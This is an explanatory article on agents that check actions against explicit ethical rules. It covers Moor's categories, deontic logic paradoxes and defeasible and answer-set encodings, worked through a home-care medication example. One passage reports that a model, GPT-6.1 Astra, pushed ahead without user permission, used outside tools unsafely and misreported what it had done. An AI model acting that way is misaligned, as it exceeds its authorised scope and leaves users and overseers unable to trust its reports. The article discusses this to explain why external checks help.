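# Agents that check actions against a base of ethical rules and explain violations

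## What a compliance-checking agent is

A compliance-checking agent is software that stores explicit ethical rules, compares each action it is about to take with them, and reports which rule the action would break and why. The checker may be part of the agent that acts or a separate module attached to it. The idea is about twenty years old and comes from machine ethics, the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of machines themselves ethically acceptable. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes an early medical example. When a patient refused an antibiotic that could cure an infection, the program advised the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind, and gave its reasoning. The nurse was free to ignore the advice, and nobody ever tried the program on a ward.

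Compliance checking is a current concern because AI systems now act on their users' behalf. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. A successor did not follow until November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

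### Norms, violations and compliance

A norm is a rule about conduct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that follow norms, gives examples from law (traffic rules), custom (queuing) and ethics (treating job applicants fairly). Most of what people ordinarily call rules are regulative norms, which make something obligatory, forbidden or permitted. Constitutive norms establish that one thing counts as another. In Alcaraz's example, taking an item out of a shop without paying counts as stealing, unless the person taking it is the shop's manager. A machine that has only the rule "do not steal" cannot apply it to anything it observes, because cameras and databases register items and doors but not theft.

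The two kinds of norm soon have to be used together. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a driver who must not proceed at a red light but may turn right at one if it is safe. Human drivers see at once that the permission is an exception to the prohibition. A program can identify the exception only if someone has also written down that turning right counts as proceeding, and it can judge safety only with a further rule, such as that moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

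A violation is a state of affairs in which an obligation is in force and is not met. This covers forbidden acts too, since a prohibition is an obligation to refrain. A driver who turns right at a red light when it is safe commits no violation, not even an excusable one, because the prohibition is not in force for that turn. An action complies with a set of norms if it violates none of them. Compliance in this sense is yes-or-no, and Alcaraz contrasts it with other areas of ethics, where compromise between competing values is normal. Serving a patient well on Monday does not offset breaching their confidence on Tuesday. Whether a yes-or-no test can capture ethical conduct is disputed.

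### The home-care assistant

A small constructed case makes the rest easier to follow. A software assistant helps to look after a patient at home. It keeps the medication list, issues reminders and can send messages. It works under five rules:

- R1: Do not disclose a patient's medical information.
- R2: Disclosure is permitted if the patient consents.
- R3: In an emergency, tell the ambulance crew what the patient takes. R3 outranks R1.
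- R4: If R1 was in force and was broken, inform the patient the same day.
- R5: Sending the medication list to anyone outside the care team counts as disclosure.

R5 is a constitutive norm and the other four are regulative. The patient's daughter has asked for the medication list, and the assistant is about to email it to her. The records contain no consent from the patient, and there is no emergency.

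### The parts of the agent

The norm base is the stored set of rules. For the assistant, it consists of R1 to R5 and the ranking of R3 above R1, which is included because those two rules conflict when an ambulance arrives. Neufeld similarly defines a normative system as constitutive norms, regulative norms, and a priority relation to settle conflicts between them. People may write the rules by hand, or a program may learn them from cases that people have judged, as the medical adviser did.

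To judge the email, the agent needs facts about the case as well as rules: the message contains the medication list, the recipient is the daughter, the daughter is not on the care team, the records contain no consent, and nobody has reported an emergency. In Neufeld's system, a labelling function provides these facts. It takes the current situation and returns the list of statements true in it. It does not have to predict how the situation will develop.

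A reasoner then combines the rules and facts. Neufeld uses a theorem prover, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. To test a single action, it only needs to check whether the statements imply that the action is forbidden. In the email example, the daughter is outside the care team, so sending her the list counts as disclosure under R5, and R1 forbids disclosure. R2 would lift the prohibition only with consent, and there is none. R3 does not apply either, and even if it did, it covers only the ambulance crew.

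The checker finds that the email would violate R1. R4 does not apply yet, because the assistant has not sent anything. The effect of this verdict depends on how the designers have connected the checker to the rest of the system. The rule-based governor that Nallur describes reviews every plan, and the agent may carry out a plan only if the governor approves it. A normative supervisor removes non-compliant actions from the agent's options before the agent chooses. The medical adviser did neither and left the decision to the nurse.

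The last part is the explanation, which here could read, "Emailing the list to the daughter would disclose medical information, because she is not on the care team. R1 forbids this. The patient has not consented and there is no emergency." A bare refusal would leave a care worker guessing, but from this explanation she knows that the obvious next step is to ask the patient for consent. According to Nallur, one advantage of checking actions against explicit constraints is that the system can identify which constraint blocked the action. The agent can build its explanation from the steps that led to the verdict, since they are also the reasons for it.

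Keeping the parts separate also helps people find mistakes. Suppose the daughter joined the care team last week and nobody updated the records. The reasoner would then reach a wrong verdict by valid steps, and the remedy would be to correct that fact and leave the rules alone. Or suppose the daughter asks the assistant by phone to read the list aloud. R5 covers sending the list but not reading it aloud, so the checker would find no violation, although any nurse would recognise one. Nallur regards this as a basic weakness of rule-based systems, because designers must decide beforehand which rules to include and the system copes badly with situations they did not foresee.

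### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The usual terms for classifying such an agent come from the philosopher James Moor, who set them out in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and restated them for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. His weakest category, the ethical impact agent, includes any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. For example, a cash machine checks the customer's funds and pays out the right amount, and an aircraft's warning device alerts the pilot when the ground is near. Engineers built the cash machine not to short-change people, but it contains no statement that short-changing them is wrong.

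An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules of conduct, applies them to varied situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when they conflict. Moor describes such agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. Moor's prime example is a normal adult human. Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses the value of Moor's scheme for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act.

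Engineers could easily build the home-care assistant as an implicit agent by restricting its address book to the care team. The daughter would then never receive the list, even after the patient had consented, and neither would the ambulance crew. The assistant also could not give a reason for withholding the list, because it would contain no representation of the rules. With R1 to R5 in a norm base, the program reads the rules, combines them with facts and can cite them afterwards, which makes it an explicit agent. Moor thinks that asking a robot to justify its decisions is probably the most credible way to judge its ethical competence, because people often disagree about the right answer.

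The checker still decides far less than a person would. People chose its rules, and it cannot conclude that R1 is a bad rule or that this patient is an exception nobody thought of. It also falls somewhat short of Moor's description of an explicit agent, since it resolves the conflict between R1 and R3 only by consulting a ranking that someone wrote in advance. Moor does not think a machine needs consciousness to make sound ethical decisions, any more than a chess program needs it to play well. As for blame, he suggests that if a robot that is not a full ethical agent behaves badly, people can identify it as the cause and repair or reprogram it.

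Not everyone would call the checker explicit. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) object that Moor's distinction depends on the machine's internal logic, which outsiders often cannot inspect. They base the distinction on what the machine is able to do. An agent meets an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation. An agent counts as explicit only if some theory of ethical action predicts its behavior better than any rival theory does, and nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. By this standard, they class an unmanned vehicle as implicit when it is fitted with roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a module meant to keep military robots within the laws of war. A home-care assistant whose checker reliably blocks every forbidden email would also be implicit.

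If an implicit agent does harm, Dyrkolbotn and colleagues treat the harm as evidence of a defect, as with a toaster that electrocutes its owner, and the ordinary law of product liability applies. A hospital would probably want that outcome for a medication list. But they classify machines by whether they could do wrong, whereas Moor classifies them by whether they have rules to reason with. Moor's distinction is more useful for explaining violations, because an explanation depends on the rules, and under it the checker is an explicit agent.

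### Penalties and written instructions

Two other ways of getting a machine to respect a rule look similar from outside. The first is to penalise violations during training. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and designers can subtract points for conduct they want to discourage. Training produces a policy, a learned habit of choosing certain actions in certain situations. The policy does not contain the rule itself. Alcaraz objects that such methods don't guarantee what exactly the system has learnt, or which norm it will prioritise when two conflict. If the penalty is simply added to the other rewards, a large enough reward can also outweigh it.

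Neufeld measured the difference in a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects food in a maze and can earn extra points by eating a ghost. The norm base prohibited eating the ghost. Neufeld trained the agents for 9,000 games and tested them over 1,000, with and without a penalty during training and with and without a check on each move during the test.

| Penalty in training | Check during play | Ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
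|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.851 | 68.5% | 441.71 |
| yes | no | 0.142 | 82.0% | 433.74 |
| no | yes | 0.0 | 46.6% | 25.22 |
| yes | yes | 0.001 | 86.3% | 448.23 |

The same norm base and theorem prover supplied both the penalties and the checks, so the comparison isolates the effect of when the verdict is applied. Training with penalties cut violations to a sixth but did not eliminate them. A heavier penalty would not obviously help, since Neufeld proves that its size does not affect which policies count as compliant, and a second training method, which put compliance ahead of the score, produced identical figures. The check removed the violations, but an agent that had learnt to play without the rule played badly under it. Combining penalties in training with the check worked best. The one ghost in the last row was eaten by accident, when the player ran into it at the moment of swallowing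 the pellet that makes ghosts edible. This is a toy game with a single rule, so the exact proportions should not be expected to carry over to a care home.

A written instruction to a language model, a system that generates text and increasingly takes actions through software tools, can also be mistaken for a compliance-checking agent. An operator can include R1 in the model's instructions in plain words, much as it appears in a norm base. This makes a forbidden email less likely, but no separate step uses R1 and the facts to derive that a particular email is forbidden, and nothing stops the email if the model produces it anyway.

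GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of how that can go wrong. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission and at times turned to outside tools even where this might be unsafe. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task runs into friction. A yes-or-no norm doesn't allow for such a trade-off. The model was also not always honest about what it had and had not done, so asking it to explain its actions would be unreliable. A language model generates its account of its own conduct the same way it generates other text, and that account may not match what happened. A checker can build its explanation from the recorded steps of the check.

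A designer can use a language model and a checker together. The model could draft the email to the daughter, and the checker could check the draft before it reaches the mail server. Enforcing R1 would then no longer depend on the model following it, as long as the facts are right and every message is checked. If the model also had an unchecked file-sharing tool, the list could still leave the house that way.

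## How obligations, exceptions and breaches are written in logic

The home-care assistant's five rules are still in English, and someone has to rewrite them in a formal language with fixed rules of inference before a reasoner can derive that the email to the daughter is forbidden. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, supplies such languages. The best-known one gives wrong results in some very simple cases, and many features of the languages that compliance checkers use today come from attempts to avoid those mistakes.

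### Standard deontic logic

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright introduced standard deontic logic in the early 1950s. It adds an operator O to propositional logic, which has symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Op means that p is obligatory. The operators P and F are abbreviations defined using O. Pp means that p is permitted because its opposite is not obligatory (¬O¬p), and Fp means that p is forbidden because its opposite is obligatory (O¬p). If d stands for "the assistant discloses the patient's medical information", R1 becomes O¬d.

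Hatschka (2022), in *Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming*, explains the three principles that govern O on top of the usual laws of logic:

- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, so is Op. Anything true on logical grounds alone is also obligatory.
- Distribution: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it is obligatory that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then q is obligatory.
- Consistency: Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

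Each situation can be pictured as having a set of ideal alternatives in which everyone does what they ought to do. Op is true in a situation if p holds in all of its ideal alternatives. The consistency principle then requires only that each situation has at least one ideal alternative.

Necessitation has the odd result that every situation contains obligations. For example, it is a theorem that the assistant either sends the email or doesn't, so it is obligatory that it either sends it or doesn't. Some logicians do not worry about this because nobody can violate such an obligation. Necessitation and distribution together cause a more serious problem. Under them, if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq, which means that whatever follows logically from fulfilling an obligation is also obligatory.

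Ross's paradox shows the problem with treating whatever a duty implies as a duty too. Suppose a person has a duty to mail a letter (m). Mailing it implies mailing it or burning it (b), because m ∨ b is true whenever m is. From Om the logic therefore derives O(m ∨ b), a duty to mail the letter or burn it, and a person who burns the letter fulfills that duty. In the same way, R4's duty to inform the patient of a breach would imply a duty to inform the patient or wipe the message log, which an assistant could fulfill by wiping the log. The Good Samaritan paradox has the same source. If Jones ought to help Smith, the victim of a mugging, the logic derives that there ought to be a mugging, because helping the victim of a mugging implies that there is one.

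A checker needs to derive some obligations from others. Sending the list to the daughter implies disclosing it, so not disclosing it implies not sending it, and standard deontic logic therefore derives a ban on the email from R1. It does so by the same principle that produces the duty to mail or burn. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, treat whether a logic should close norms under logical implication as a design question. For a checker, the safe choice is to let an obligation pass from one act to another only where somebody has written a rule, such as R5, that connects the two.

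In Plato's dilemma, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child suddenly needs to go to hospital, and she cannot do both. Standard deontic logic merges the two obligations into one, so she ought to do both. Since that is impossible, it implies a contradiction (written ⊥), and O⊥ follows. A contradiction implies every statement, so O⊥ yields Oq for any q, and she would be obliged even to rob a bank. Logicians call this deontic explosion. R1 and R3 conflict whenever an ambulance crew needs the medication list, and from then on everything the assistant could do would be obligatory. A usable rule language has to prevent a conflict from making everything obligatory, and it needs a way to state which rule prevails.

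### Exceptions and contrary-to-duty obligations

The fence scenario has three regulations for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. The seaside clause is an exception, so an owner on the coast who puts up a fence has done nothing wrong and can paint it any colour. The white-paint clause is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which comes into force because someone has violated another obligation. An inland owner with a white fence is still in breach, but less seriously than one with a green fence.

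Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, warn against rewriting the paint clause as "there may be a fence if it is white", which would turn a breach into a lawful option. Hatschka compares the breach to forgetting a friend's birthday. One should still send good wishes a few days later, but sending them on the day would have been better. If R4 were an exception, the assistant could email the list to anyone as long as it told the patient by evening.

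Standard deontic logic cannot express either clause properly. An exception withdraws a conclusion when new facts come in, but in this logic new facts never remove a conclusion. The paint clause leads to a contradiction. Having a white fence implies having a fence, so a duty to have a white fence implies a duty to have a fence, but the regulations forbid fences. R4 has the same problem, because the assistant can truthfully inform the patient of a disclosure only if there was one, so the duty to inform would imply a duty to disclose.

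The ordinary "if … then" does not help either. Here i stands for informing the patient. If R4 is written as O(d → i), it already follows from R1, and so does O(d → q) for any q, so a single breach would commit the assistant to anything. If R4 is written as d → Oi, it is true whenever the assistant discloses nothing, and so is every other conditional that begins with d. The rule language therefore needs its own conditional. R4 also needs two separate conditions, that the ban on disclosure is in force and that a disclosure has taken place.

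### Defeasible deontic logic

Defeasible deontic logic meets these demands with fairly simple means. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines the version with permissions, and *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) uses the logic in a normative supervisor. A theory in this logic consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation, which is a list of statements such as t > s, meaning that rule t is stronger than rule s.

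A rule has a label, some conditions and, in the basic form, a single conclusion, which is either a plain statement or its negation. No rule can conclude "mail or burn", so Ross's paradox does not arise. The arrow between conditions and conclusion gives the strength of the rule:

- A strict rule, a → q, holds without exception. Whenever a is true, q follows.
- A defeasible rule, a ⇒ q, supports q unless there is evidence to the contrary.
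- A defeater, a ⇝ q, never establishes q. It can only stop another rule from establishing ¬q.

A letter after the arrow gives the type of conclusion. A rule marked C is constitutive, and its conclusion is a further fact. A rule marked O is regulative, and its conclusion is an obligation, so a ⇒O q makes q obligatory when a holds. Conditions can include obligations, so one rule can depend on whether another is in force.

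A defeater with the letter O is a natural way to write a permission. Governatori and colleagues show why an obligation rule would not work, using the example of a sign that permits U-turns at a traffic light. If the sign were an obligation rule that outranked the general ban, every driver who reached it would have to make a U-turn. Similarly, R2 should not be an obligation rule, because the patient's consent would then require the assistant to disclose.

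An obligation to do q is provable if the facts already contain it. Otherwise all of the following must hold:

1. The facts do not state that q is not obligatory, that ¬q is obligatory, or that ¬q is permitted.
2. At least one strict or defeasible obligation rule for q is applicable, meaning that all its conditions hold.
3. Every rule for ¬q fails in one of three ways. The reasoner may discard it, because one of its conditions does not hold. If it is an obligation rule, a stronger applicable rule for q of any kind may defeat it. If it is a defeater, only a stronger applicable obligation rule for q can defeat it.

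Neufeld and colleagues describe this as a three-phase argument that gives a reason for q, then every reason against it, then an answer to each objection. The rule that answers an objection can differ from the one that gave the first reason, so several rules can jointly support a conclusion that none of them could defend alone. Strict rules are harder to defeat, and if a strict rule's conditions come only from facts and other strict rules, nothing can defeat its conclusion.

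The logic's conditions for refuting an obligation mirror the ones above. The logic refutes an obligation to do q if that obligation is not a fact and one of three things is true: a fact rules it out, no obligation rule for q is applicable, or some applicable rule for ¬q is not opposed by a stronger rule. The checker can therefore establish that a ban is not in force, instead of merely failing to find one. An act is weakly permitted when the logic refutes the obligation to refrain from it.

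An unresolved conflict between two rules does not affect the logic's other conclusions. Suppose one rule bans vehicles from a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and neither rule is ranked above the other. The logic then derives neither the ban nor the duty to enter. Governatori and colleagues prove that no act can be derived as both obligatory and forbidden, provided that the superiority relation has no cycles and the given facts do not conflict.

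### The five rules in formal notation

The home-care rules appear below in this notation. The letter x stands for a recipient, and a rule containing x is shorthand for one copy of the rule per recipient. The condition outside(x) means x is not on the care team.

```
R1(x):                              ⇒O  ¬disclose(x)
R2(x):   consent(x)                 ⇝O  disclose(x)
R3:      emergency                  ⇒O  disclose(crew)
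R4(x):   O¬disclose(x), disclose(x) ⇒O  inform(x)
R5a(x):  send(x), outside(x)        →C  disclose(x)
R5b(x):  outside(x), O¬disclose(x)  ⇒O  ¬send(x)

R3 > R1(crew)
```

R1 has no conditions, so it is always applicable, though other rules can block it. The English version of R3 uses "tell" for the ambulance crew, but its logical form concludes disclose(crew) because two rules conflict only if their conclusions are exact opposites. If R3 concluded tell(crew), the reasoner would not detect a conflict with R1, and the ranking would have no effect.

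R5 has two forms. R5a applies after a message has gone out and classifies the event as a disclosure. R5b applies before it goes out and extends the ban on disclosure to the concrete act of sending. Neufeld and colleagues use the second form for actions, so that x is forbidden if x counts as y and y is forbidden. Although R5b expresses a constitutive norm, it belongs among the regulative rules because its conclusion is an obligation. The same inference does not hold for obligations to perform an action. An obligation to disclose to the crew does not make sending the list obligatory, since the assistant could also read it out over the phone.

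For the email to the daughter, the facts are outside(daughter) and outside(crew). There is no fact consent(daughter) and no fact emergency. The derivation runs as follows:

1. R1(daughter) has no conditions, so it is applicable. It supports ¬disclose(daughter).
2. The only rule for the opposite conclusion is R2(daughter). It needs consent(daughter), which is not among the facts, so the reasoner discards it. R3 concerns the crew and has no bearing here.
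3. The obligation ¬disclose(daughter) is therefore provable. R1 is in force for the daughter.
4. R5b(daughter) needs outside(daughter), which is a fact, and the obligation from line 3. It is applicable and supports ¬send(daughter).
5. No rule supports send(daughter).
6. The obligation ¬send(daughter) is provable, so the email is forbidden.
7. R4(daughter) needs disclose(daughter), and the assistant has sent nothing. The reasoner discards R4, and there is no duty to inform the patient of anything.

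If the fact consent(daughter) is added, R1(daughter) is still applicable, but so is R2(daughter), and no obligation rule against disclosure outranks R2(daughter). The logic therefore refutes the obligation ¬disclose(daughter). R5b(daughter) loses one of its conditions and is no longer applicable, so the assistant may send the email. It is not obliged to, because a defeater establishes no obligation. Once the email is sent, R5a derives disclose(daughter) from send(daughter). This satisfies one of R4's two conditions, but R4 is not applicable because the other condition, that R1 is in force, does not hold.

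In an emergency without consent, the ambulance crew's copy of R1, R1(crew), supports ¬disclose(crew), while R3 supports disclose(crew). R3 is stronger, so the assistant has an obligation to disclose to the crew. The logic refutes the ban on disclosure to them, and with it the ban on sending them the list. R4(crew) has no effect after the list is sent, because R1 was not in force for the crew. The daughter's copy of R1 is unaffected, so the email to her remains forbidden during the emergency. Without the ranking, the two rules would block each other and the assistant would be free to leave the crew uninformed.

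If the list reaches the daughter without the patient's consent, R5a supplies the fact disclose(daughter), while lines 1 to 3 still prove the obligation ¬disclose(daughter). The logic accepts both because Op does not imply p. An obligation together with the opposite fact is a violation, which makes R4(daughter) applicable, so the assistant must inform the patient.

### Permissions, penalties and running time

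R2 can lift the ban without any ranking, but proving that disclosure is positively permitted would require R2 to rank above R1. This is because the conditions that Governatori and colleagues set for permission require a stronger opposing rule for every applicable obligation rule against the act. The ranking makes no difference to the check on the email, which only requires that the ban be lifted. It would matter if someone added a rule that began "if disclosure is permitted, then …", because that rule would not fire without the ranking, even with a signed consent form.

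The logic has a second notation for contrary-to-duty obligations. The rule ⇒O a ⊗ b makes a obligatory and, if a is not fulfilled, makes b obligatory as well. Governatori and colleagues use it for contracts. In one, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, failing that pay 5 per cent interest, and failing that pay 10 per cent. A customer who pays the full sum with 10 per cent interest has complied with the contract if the three duties form one chain, but has violated two of them if they are separate rules. The chain is often the better reading for commercial penalties, but R4 should remain a separate rule because telling a patient about a confidentiality leak does not undo it.

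The English R4 applies if R1 *was* in force, but the formula requires R1 to be in force at the moment of the check. If the assistant wrongly sends the list in the morning and the patient consents at lunchtime, R2 blocks R1 from then on, and the duty to report the morning's breach disappears. The simplest repair is to record the breach as a fact when it occurs and make R4 depend on that record.

All of this can be computed efficiently. Governatori and colleagues prove that the time needed to derive every obligation and permission grows linearly with the size of the theory, measured as the number of rules plus the number of times statements occur in it.

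### Answer set programming

Hatschka and colleagues instead write norms in answer set programming, an established form of logic programming with fast general-purpose solvers. The solver searches for whole sets of conclusions rather than proving them one at a time. Each set, called an answer set, must be consistent, satisfy all the rules and contain only supported conclusions. Each answer set describes one acceptable way for the agent to handle the situation.

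A rule has its conclusion on the left of the sign `:-` and its conditions on the right. A minus sign means that something is definitely false, while `not` means only that there is no evidence for it. A rule with nothing on the left is a hard constraint, and the solver rejects any answer set in which its conditions hold. Weak constraints begin with `:~` and end with a weight and a level. An answer set may violate them, but each violation adds a penalty equal to the weight. The solver minimises the total penalty at the highest level first, then breaks ties at each lower level in turn.

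Every norm base in this approach starts from the same eleven lines, the common core:

```
(1)  O(X) v -O(X) :- act(X).
(2)  F(X) v -F(X) :- act(X).
(3)  :- O(X), -Dia(X).
(4)  -Dia(X) :- -Do(X), act(X).
(5)  :- O(X), F(X).
(6)  Do(X) v -Do(X) :- act(X).
(7)  :- F(X), Do(X).
(8)  Happens(X) :- Do(X).
(9)  :- Do(X), -Dia(X).
(10) :~ O(X). [1:1]
(11) :~ F(X). [1:1]
```

Here act(X) marks X as an action to reason about, and Do(X) means that the agent takes it. -Dia(X) means that the action is impossible or that the agent has decided against it. Lines 1, 2 and 6 make the solver guess whether each action is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent takes it. The hard constraints remove invalid guesses, such as an action that is both obligatory and forbidden, or one that is obligatory but not taken. Four combinations remain for a single action: obligatory and done, forbidden and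 not done, and, if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden, done or not done. Lines 10 and 11 add a small penalty for every obligation and prohibition, so that none appears without a reason.

The reasons come from further weak constraints at higher levels. To make mailing a letter obligatory, the programmer adds `:~ -O(mail). [1:2]`, which penalizes every answer set that lacks the obligation. With mailing and burning both marked as actions, the solver returns two answer sets. Both contain an obligation to mail and none to burn, and they differ only in whether the agent also burns the letter. A hard constraint against doing both removes the answer set in which the letter is burned, and Ross's paradox no longer arises.

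Hatschka and colleagues use a series of such puzzles to identify six kinds of obligation, each with its own pattern. Prohibitions follow the same patterns, with F in place of O.

| Kind of obligation | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Regular | `:~ -O(o). [w:l]` |
| Conditional | `:~ -O(o), condition. [w:l]` |
| Any one of several acts | `:~ -O(o1), -O(o2), …, -O(on). [w:l]` |
| Several acts, all of them necessary | `:~ not Conj. [w:l]` with `Conj :- O(o1), …, O(on).` |
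| With an exception | `:~ -O(o), not Exception. [1:2]` |
| Contrary-to-duty | `:~ -Do(o1), -O(o2). [1:2]` |

The method has five steps. The programmer decides which kind each norm belongs to, finds the actions that exclude one another, encodes the norms with suitable weights and levels, adds hard constraints for the incompatible actions, and adds any remaining background information. To set the levels, the programmer starts from a list of which norms outrank which. Norms that outrank nothing go to level 2, norms that outrank only those go to level 3, and so on.

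R1 and R3 make a good test, because they conflict. R1 is a regular prohibition. R3 is a conditional obligation and outranks it, so it goes one level higher. For disclosure to the ambulance crew, the additions to the core are:

```
act(disclose).
:~ -F(disclose). [1:2]                       % R1
:~ -O(disclose), Happens(emergency). [1:3]   % R3
```

During an emergency, with Happens(emergency) among the facts, the candidates have these costs:

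| Candidate | Level 3 (R3) | Level 2 (R1) | Level 1 (core) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure obligatory, assistant discloses | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disclosure forbidden, assistant does not disclose | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither, assistant discloses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither, assistant does not disclose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Only the candidate with the obligation to disclose has no penalty at level 3, so it is selected regardless of the penalties at lower levels. Without the emergency, the R3 constraint adds no penalty in any row. The candidate that forbids disclosure is then selected because it is the only one with no penalty at level 2, and the assistant does not disclose the list. Both results agree with defeasible deontic logic.

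### Conflicts and breaches in the two languages

The languages give different results when the conflicting rules are not ranked. If R1 and R3 were both at level 2, the solver would return two answer sets during an emergency, one in which the assistant must disclose to the crew and one in which it must not, and the agent could choose between them. Defeasible deontic logic would derive neither obligation. Disclosing and not disclosing would both pass the check in either language, but the answer sets would still show that two duties conflicted.

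Levels also rank rules that nobody meant to compare. Suppose A outranks B, B outranks C, and a fourth rule D has no stated relation to any of them. The procedure puts C and D at level 2, B at level 3 and A at level 4, so A and B outrank D. Hatschka and colleagues acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable and that some normative systems may have solutions that cannot be compared. The superiority relation avoids this because it contains only the pairs that someone has written down.

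Weights allow lesser duties to add up. If three minor obligations together matter as much as one major one, the programmer gives each of the three a weight of k and the major one 3k, all at the same level. The superiority relation in defeasible deontic logic doesn't allow this, because a stronger rule beats each weaker one separately, however many there are. That seems right for confidentiality, since a dozen small conveniences shouldn't add up to a reason for leaking a medical record. A programmer can get the same effect in answer set programming by putting confidentiality at a higher level than the conveniences.

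The treatment of broken duties matters more for an agent that has to explain violations. In another classic puzzle, Chisholm's paradox, Jones ought to go to help his neighbours but doesn't. Hatschka's program returns a single answer set for this case, and it contains no obligation to help. The core allows an obligation only together with the act that fulfils it, so the answer set leaves out any duty that the agent is certain not to perform. Hatschka defends this by reading O as the best thing to do in the circumstances. That is reasonable for choosing the next action, but it means that no answer set can contain a violation, which is an obligation that is in force and not met.

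Costs do not reliably indicate breaches. In the emergency above, the winning candidate has a cost of 1 under R1, although the assistant did nothing wrong. A program that reported every cost as a breach would wrongly report one here. Writing the emergency as an explicit exception to R1 avoids this, because the constraint then adds no cost when the exception holds.

R4 needs similar care because the contrary-to-duty pattern tests only what the agent did, not whether the original duty was in force. Hatschka's encoding of the fence scenario therefore repeats the seaside exception in the paint clause. R4 would likewise have to repeat the consent and emergency exceptions, and anyone who added an exception to R1 would have to remember to add it to R4. A shared label for all the exceptions makes this easier. In defeasible deontic logic, R4 refers directly to the obligation ¬disclose(x), so every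 exception to R1 automatically applies to R4 as well.

Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre later presented DELX in *Deontic Equilibrium Logic with eXplicit negation*. This logic applies obligation and prohibition only to single statements and translates into ordinary answer set programs. Cabalar and Moar built the tool deolingo on it. They report that DELX handles defeasible obligations, separates explicit from implicit permission and distinguishes a genuine dilemma from a contrary-to-duty case.

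### Lasting duties and program size

Neither basic language is well suited to expressing a duty to keep something true over time. Hatschka and colleagues give the example "See to it that the child stays dry." Besides not pouring water on the child, the agent may also have to keep the child indoors because it is about to rain. A duty to keep the medication list private is similar. R5 does not apply if the assistant leaves the list open on a screen and the daughter walks in, just as it does not apply if the assistant reads the list aloud.

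Deadlines cause a related problem. Both formalisations treat "inform the patient the same day" as a single statement, so another part of the system has to track the time and report at midnight if the assistant has not done it. Temporal logics can express "always" and "until", but Neufeld and colleagues point out that linear temporal logic, the usual choice for specifying safe behaviour, cannot properly handle an obligation that depends on the violation of another. Hatschka and colleagues suggest extensions of answer set programming with temporal operators for norms of this sort.

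The home-care rules are short in either language, but defeasible deontic logic needs a copy of most rules for each recipient, and the number of copies grows quickly when rules refer to places or combinations of people. Neufeld and colleagues found it faster to generate the constitutive rules afresh for each situation than to store every possible one. An answer set program can use variables, but some norms still need many constraints when encoded directly. For example, a direct encoding of a duty to do n things that are only worth doing together penalises every other combination, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 weak constraints, or 1,023 for ten acts. The auxiliary label in the table of patterns reduces that to one weak constraint and one rule. Hatschka and colleagues still name large programs as a main limitation of their approach.

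Answer set programming in general has no linear-time guarantee, because the solver searches among combinations of guesses. It is not necessarily slower in practice, and on the Pac-Man games that both groups used, the answer-set supervisor was the faster of the two. A designer can also combine the languages. *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Governatori, 2024) expresses the logic's proof conditions as an answer set program, so people can write rules like R1 to R5 in defeasible deontic logic and run them on a standard solver.

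## Connecting the rules to facts about the world

Defeasible deontic logic could forbid the email to the daughter only because its facts already used the same words as the rules. A working assistant starts with a request to the mail program that contains an address, a line of text and an attachment called `tuesday.pdf`, and none of the five rules mentions addresses or attachments. R1 may be the right rule about confidentiality, but the assistant can't apply it because nothing connects the PDF file to a patient's medical information.

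### From an attachment to a disclosure

Someone has to supply the connection in small steps:

1. The file `tuesday.pdf` is a copy of the medication list.
2. The address belongs to the patient's daughter.
3. The daughter is not on the care team.
4. Emailing a file as an attachment counts as sending it.
5. Sending the medication list to anyone outside the care team counts as disclosure (R5).

Lines 1 to 3 are facts that the assistant might get from the file store, the address book and the staff list. Lines 4 and 5 are constitutive norms that form a chain, since "sending" is the conclusion of one and a condition of the other. R1 applies at the end of the chain.

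Line 4 could easily be missing, for instance if the programmer was thinking only of the assistant's chat function when she defined "sending". The checker would still derive that the assistant must not send the list to the daughter, but it wouldn't classify the email as sending. It would therefore allow the email, and its report would look the same as for a harmless message.

With an obligation, a missing link has the opposite effect. Suppose the list has leaked, R4 is in force, and the assistant phones the patient that afternoon to tell her. If no rule counts a phone call as informing someone, a checker that looks for a record of informing will find none at midnight and will report a violation that never happened. Somebody will complain about the false report and add the missing rule. Gaps under prohibitions are likely to last longer, because nobody complains about an email that went out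 unnoticed.

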